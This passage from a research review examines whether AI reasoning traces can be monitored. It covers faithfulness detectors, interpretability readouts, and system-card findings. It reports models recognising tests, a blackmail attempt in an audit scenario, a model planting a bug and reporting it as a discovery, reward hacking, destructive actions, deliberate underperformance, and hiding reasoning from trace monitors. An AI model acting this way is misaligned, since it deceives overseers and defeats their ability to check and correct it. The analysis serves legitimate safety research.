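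2. The software divides the trace into five equal phases and averages the states in each phase, separately for each layer. This gives a grid of layers by phases.
3. For questions with both a faithful and an unfaithful trace, the researchers calculate the average difference between the two in each cell of the grid.
4. They pick the words whose lens directions best match that difference, and call these words anchors.
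5. For a new trace, the software measures how closely the state in each cell matches the anchors, and a linear classifier turns the results into a verdict.

The classifier receives three summaries. The first, called Map, is one number per cell:

m = Σ s(w) · r(w) / Σ s(w),

where s(w) is how well anchor w matched the difference in step 4, and r(w) is how well it matches the new trace. With s-values of 0.3 for "check" and 0.1 for "context", and r-values of 0.2 and 0.4, m is (0.06 + 0.04) / 0.4 = 0.25. Profile gives each anchor's average match over the trace, and Dynamics records whether the matches keep changing in the same direction from one cell to the next.

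Wang and colleagues tested VERITAS on the four parts of FaithCoT-Bench and on BonaFide, a dataset by Gur-Arieh and co-authors (2026). BonaFide contains traces from ten models that followed a misleading hint. A trace counts as faithful if it acknowledges the hint. The table shows balanced accuracy with Qwen3 as the reading model. Balanced accuracy is the average of a method's accuracy on faithful traces and its accuracy on unfaithful traces, so random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

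| Dataset | Early answering | Text judge | Last-token probe | VERITAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 0.578 | 0.673 | 0.730 | 0.765 |
| LogiQA | 0.695 | 0.606 | 0.561 | 0.719 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.722 | 0.571 | 0.559 | 0.768 |
| HLE-Bio | 0.505 | 0.444 | 0.517 | 0.641 |
| BonaFide | 0.537 | 0.581 | 0.819 | 0.852 |

VERITAS has the highest balanced accuracy on every dataset, but some of its lead comes from how the comparison was set up. The text judges were small models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues also gave extra weight to the rarer label when they trained the VERITAS classifier, but not when they trained the probes, and this weighting tends to raise balanced accuracy. AUROC is less sensitive to that choice. By that measure, a probe averaged over all the tokens was slightly ahead of VERITAS on BonaFide (0.898 against 0.883) and almost level with it on TruthfulQA (0.798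 against 0.804). On AQuA, VERITAS kept a clear lead over the last-token probe (0.840 against 0.788). The HLE-Bio result of 0.641 is weak, and it is also uncertain because that part has only 161 traces on 41 questions. A rough 95 per cent interval would run from 0.57 to 0.72.

A classifier trained on one part of FaithCoT-Bench kept 88 to 90 per cent of its balanced accuracy when tested on another part. But guessing would score 0.5, about 69 per cent of the classifier's original 0.72, so the classifier lost roughly a third of its advantage over chance.

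The more basic problem is that VERITAS mostly reads the hidden states of a model that didn't write the reasoning. Qwen3 4B wrote none of the FaithCoT-Bench traces, and Llama 3.1 8B wrote about a quarter of them. When a model processes a trace it didn't write, its hidden states can contain only what it can infer from the question and the text, so VERITAS can't detect a cause that left no sign in either. VERITAS may well have learned to use hidden states to pick up the same signs that the experts found in the text.

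The anchors are consistent with this. On BonaFide, faithful traces matched words such as "text", "provided" and "statement" more strongly than unfaithful ones did. The faithful traces there discuss the hint, so a reader would naturally associate them with such words. Comparison with a classifier trained on the wording alone would show how much the hidden states add, but Wang and colleagues don't include one. CIE-Scorer doesn't have this problem, because it traces circuits in the same model that wrote the traces.

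### When unfaithful traces are rare

A detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.765 can still raise many false alarms when unfaithful traces are relatively rare, as CRV did when incorrect steps were rare. Balanced accuracy averages the detector's accuracy on unfaithful and faithful traces, and the two rates may differ. If both were 76.5 per cent, VERITAS would catch 62 of AQuA's 81 unfaithful traces and wrongly flag 64 of its 273 faithful ones, so about half of its flags would be right.

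In general, if a share q of traces is unfaithful,

precision = 0.765q / (0.765q + 0.235(1 − q)).

For 10,000 traces, this gives:

| Unfaithful traces | Caught | False alarms | Flags that are right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 383 | 2,233 | 14.6 |
| 100 | 77 | 2,327 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 8 | 2,348 | 0.3 |

If 100 traces were unfaithful, a reviewer would have to examine about 31 flagged traces for each real case found, and the detector would still miss 23 or 24 of the 100. For half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 23.5 to about 0.8 per cent while the detector still caught as many unfaithful traces.

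Raising a detector's threshold reduces false alarms but also makes it miss more real cases. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) reports this trade-off for detectors of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the task. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, a detector with an AUROC of 0.763 caught 23 per cent of cases, and one with an AUROC of 0.947 caught 83 per cent. If reward hacking occurred 1 per cent of the time, only about one in seven flags from the better detector would be correct.

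The opposite problem arises when unfaithful traces are common. In the part of BonaFide that Wang and colleagues used, 87.5 per cent of the traces are unfaithful, because it includes only traces that followed the hint. A detector that flagged every trace would have an F1 of 0.93 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.5.

Nobody knows what share of traces is unfaithful in ordinary use, and the share depends on how "unfaithful" is defined. A detector like VERITAS could still help to choose which traces to examine first. But a person who examined the flagged traces only by reading them would have no more evidence than the FaithCoT-Bench experts had.

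## What developers and researchers report about models in use

VERITAS mostly analysed reasoning traces by running them through a model that hadn't written them. A developer has the weights of its own models, so it can examine the model that did the reasoning. Anthropic does this in its alignment audits, which look for unwanted behaviour. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to six scenarios from these audits. The lens translates a hidden state into words that the state makes the model more likely to say.

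### Recognising a test

In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an assistant with access to a company's email. It learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the readout contained "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, "leverage" at the emails about the affair, and "survival" at the news of the shutdown.

To test whether this recognition affected the model's behavior, the researchers listed 28 words and word fragments such as "fictional", "scenario" and "testing". They removed the corresponding directions from the middle layers at every token and sampled 30 responses to each of six versions of the prompt.

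| | Unaltered | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning states that the scenario is a test (%) | 71 | 3 |
| Attempts at blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

The first row was almost bound to change, because the lens selects directions that make the model more likely to write these words. The second row is better evidence, since none of the words concerns blackmail. But "scenario" and "testing" are also useful in ordinary reasoning, and removing word directions can do general damage. In an earlier experiment, removing the ten strongest directions at each token almost destroyed the model's two-step reasoning. Removing the directions for 28 unrelated words would show how much of the blackmail came from this damage. The model still refused on ethical grounds in most of the altered runs, so recognising the test was at most one reason for its good behaviour.

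Sonnet usually wrote that it had recognised this test. Gurnee and colleagues also looked for recognition that a model doesn't write down. They reduced the readout to one score, the average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" minus that of 100 unrelated words. They calculated it at the start of Claude Opus 4.6's turns in a set of audits, about 94,000 turns in total. A method based on natural language autoencoders had flagged 198 of these turns as unwritten recognition. The score separated the flagged turns from a sample of the others with an AUROC of 0.853.

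That figure measures how well two readouts agree, since nobody knows in which turns the model really recognised a test. Recognition that the model didn't write down was also rare. A threshold that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the other turns would raise about 4,700 false alarms for at most 198 real cases. The score did fall on all 11 sets of test prompts when the researchers rewrote the prompts to resemble real use, but 6 of 16 evaluations scored no higher on average than ordinary conversations.

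Other audits found words in the readout that conflicted with what the model presented. In one coding session, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug, then decided to plant one and report it as a discovery. The readout showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course and "fake" at the verb "add", before its text contained any word about deception. Such cases show that the information was present when the model made its decision. The blackmail scenario is the only one in which the researchers tested whether that information influenced the decision.

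### Two models trained to misbehave

Gurnee and colleagues also tested the lens on two models whose faults they knew. The first had learned to cheat on programming tasks. It was trained first on invented documents that describe ways to cheat, then with reinforcement learning on programming, and finally with safety training that removed only part of the problem. They gave 40 ordinary programming requests to the model from each stage and to a baseline without any of this training. They forced each response to begin with "I" and counted how often words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared among the top ten in the readout.

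These words were common in all three misbehaving versions and almost absent from the baseline. When a prompt asked for a program to check credit card numbers, the baseline's readout contained "code" and "request", while the other three readouts contained "fraud", "trick" and "hidden".

The words already appeared after the first stage, when the model had read about cheating but had not yet practised it. They could therefore reflect the subject of the documents it read as much as an intention to deceive. A better baseline would be a model trained on documents that attribute the same tricks to someone else.

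Like the model that Lindsey and colleagues traced with circuits, the second model had a hidden goal of satisfying the biases of reward models. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its readout at the start of responses, even to requests such as "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared in the readout of a baseline model without the goal, and the logit lens found neither word in the misbehaving model. The readout could help an auditor notice such a goal, although here the researchers knew which words to count.

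### Internal evidence in system cards

For Opus 4.6's system card, the document describing the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic investigated whether the model behaves well partly because it recognises tests. According to a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company inhibited the model's internal representations of being evaluated and repeated its automated audits. The model became modestly more willing to follow harmful system prompts and help with misuse, but the effects on other tests were limited.

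Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may be more likely to help with misuse in real use than in tests. Or checking whether a request is a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, and it would then do the same in real use. thezvi says this should not be hard to test. One way would be to inhibit the same representations on prompts that closely resemble real requests and see whether misuse still increases.

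Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic's interpretability analyses, described in the model's card, indicate that the model registers at the time that these actions are transgressive. This makes it less likely that the model failed to notice a rule, but it doesn't explain why the model broke it.

### GPT-6 Astra's traces

OpenAI uses traces to monitor its models for misconduct. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests. After Astra has worked on a task, a second model, called the monitor, judges how Astra approached it, for example whether a hint influenced the answer. The monitor receives only the trace, only the actions and final output, or all three.

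Given only the trace, the monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol at most trace lengths. This was mainly because Astra wrote shorter traces and more often wrote almost nothing. Among longer traces of equal length, most of the gap disappeared, but a gap remained in two sets of tests. In one of these, a patient's opinion about a health question shifted Astra's answers, but the trace gave a reason that seemed unrelated to the opinion. Earlier models made the same kind of omission in hint tests. However, Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than Sol's did.

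Astra can also solve harder maths problems than Sol without writing out the steps. The UK's AI Security Institute tested both models this way and rated each problem's difficulty by how long it takes a person. Astra could handle problems that take about 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. When a model can solve a problem without written steps, its intermediate results don't have to appear in its written reasoning.

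Astra also has more control over what its traces contain than Sol or GPT-5.5. OpenAI added instructions about the trace to ordinary questions, for example to alternate capital and small letters. Astra followed the instruction in 60.9 per cent of traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. OpenAI also asked Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly, so the written words evidently contributed nothing to the answer.

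This control can let a model evade a monitor. When OpenAI told the models to fail some questions on purpose and avoid detection, a monitor reading only the trace caught fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's deliberate failures and almost all of Sol's. In another test, Astra had to solve maths problems secretly while programming. OpenAI chose problems that the model needs written steps to solve, and a monitor with access to everything always detected the secret work. As the argument from serial depth would suggest, a model has more difficulty keeping evidence out of its trace when it needs the trace to do the task.

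In most of these tests, OpenAI instructed the model to hide something. The company found that Astra respects safety restrictions more often than Sol. In one test, though, Astra wrote much less merely because it learned that a monitor was reading the trace, and some successful attacks came with no trace.

The cause is unclear. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which repeat the same layers before producing a token. OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in architecture don't explain the increase in control, but that statement doesn't cover the ability to solve problems without a trace, which looping could plausibly improve. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, called for an industry standard on how monitorable traces must be.

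### Training pressure on a trace

In a 2025 paper, OpenAI researchers and others called trace monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo. To see one way it can fail, suppose a model earns a reward of 1 for passing a set of programming tests. It passes 40 per cent of the time if it works honestly and always if it cheats. To discourage cheating, the developer deducts 0.8 whenever a grader finds a plan to cheat in the trace.

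| Behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.4 |
| Cheats and writes the plan down | 0.2 |
| Cheats without writing the plan down | 1.0 |

With the penalty, the model gets more reward for honest work than for open cheating, but it gets the most for cheating without mentioning it in the trace. If the model ever tries this, training will reinforce it. The developer would then see fewer suspicious traces and might conclude that cheating had stopped. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Baker and co-authors in which models trained against a trace monitor learned to write harmless-looking traces while pursuing harmful strategies.

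A developer can avoid this incentive by hiding the trace from the graders during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is "fairly confident that there are no significant direct CoT [chain-of-thought] grading pressures" for Astra. Indirect pressure is harder to rule out. The same weights produce the trace and the answer, so training a model to give innocent-sounding answers might also change its traces. A reward for brevity could teach it to leave steps out. Astra's control over its traces increased during reinforcement learning. OpenAI had not seen this in previous models and is still investigating it.

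Training can change internal readouts too. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when interrupted during a task and asked for them. They then tested it without interruptions, on transcripts in which an agent had fabricated a bug and the model had to summarise progress. Training lowered its dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07 and made words such as "ethical" and "honestly" more common in the readout. Removing these and similar words raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but did not change the untrained model's score, so these words were part of the reason for the improvement.

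Here the readout and the behaviour changed together. But if a developer rewarded a model when "honest" appeared in its readout, the model might learn to produce the word without behaving more honestly.

### What outsiders can check

People outside the company that provides a model can test much less. Without the model's weights, they can't train probes on its hidden states, patch those states or trace its circuits. They also can't cut or corrupt a reasoning trace that the provider doesn't show them.

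In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to predict rulings of the European Court of Human Rights, using three kinds of instruction. OpenAI charged them for the model's hidden reasoning but showed them at most a short summary, which was often empty.

| Instructions | Hidden reasoning tokens, average | Empty summaries (%) |
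|---|---|---|
| Basic task description | 1,709 | 50 |
| Steps written by a legal expert | 2,016 | 20 |
| Steps the model derived from the court's guide | 3,550 | 7 |

Raina and colleagues decided not to evaluate summaries of models' reasoning because the summaries might misrepresent it. When outsiders can see only a summary, a hint test can still show whether a hint changes the model's answer. But if the summary doesn't mention the hint, they can't tell whether it was missing from the original reasoning trace or only from the provider's summary.

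Developers can let invited evaluators see more of a model's reasoning. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception, could read its reasoning traces on two of the three days of testing. It had no access to Sol's traces, so OpenAI instead reports Apollo's comparison with the older GPT-5.5. In 50.6 per cent of samples at the highest effort setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility that it was being tested. Partly for this reason, Apollo doesn't treat the low rates of misbehaviour it found as strong evidence about the model.

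### Papers that rely on traces

Barez and colleagues estimated how often researchers treat traces as accounts of a model's computation. They collected the 1,000 most recent preprints, up to June 2025, that were at least eight pages long and mentioned chain of thought in the abstract. They sorted these into five levels:

- L0: the paper makes no claim that traces make the model interpretable;
- L1: it makes such a claim only as framing, for instance in the introduction;
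- L2: it presents traces to people as explanations, but its main results don't depend on them;
- L3: its method treats a trace as an account of the computation, for example to diagnose errors;
- L4: it relies on traces for safety, such as human oversight or a claim that a system is fit for use.

OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted the papers after reading up to 12,000 characters of excerpts from each, including the abstract and the text around words such as "interpretability". It was prompted to identify which of the paper's claims would become false if someone proved that traces don't reflect the computation. It put 186 papers in L3 and 31 in L4, for a total of 217, or 21.7 per cent.

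This figure may be considerably too high. Barez and colleagues classified a random 100 of the papers by hand, and for 80 of them the result was within one level of GPT-4o's. That is a loose standard, because L2 and L3 are one level apart but only L3 counts towards the total. GPT-4o placed ten papers in L3 or L4 that the human reader placed lower. If the sample resembled the full set, GPT-4o would have put about 22 of the 100 in those levels, so nearly half of those classifications would be wrong. Most of the disputed papers used traces as part of a method, for instance as a training signal, without claiming that the traces explain the model.

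The share was higher in all three of the high-stakes fields that Barez and colleagues examined, though only slightly in law and finance. They added further automatic and manual checks for these fields. The samples are small, as rough 95 per cent intervals show:

| Field | Papers in L3 or L4 | Share (%) | Interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 14 of 35 | 40 | 26–56 |
| Autonomous robots | 14 of 37 | 38 | 24–54 |
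| Law and finance | 3 of 13 | 23 | 8–50 |

The figures for medicine and robots probably exceed the overall share, but 13 papers are too few to support a comparison for law and finance. Barez and colleagues also looked for uses of the trace in 276 papers whose central goal was interpretability. The trace was itself the method of interpretation in 20 of them and one component of the proposed method in another 81.
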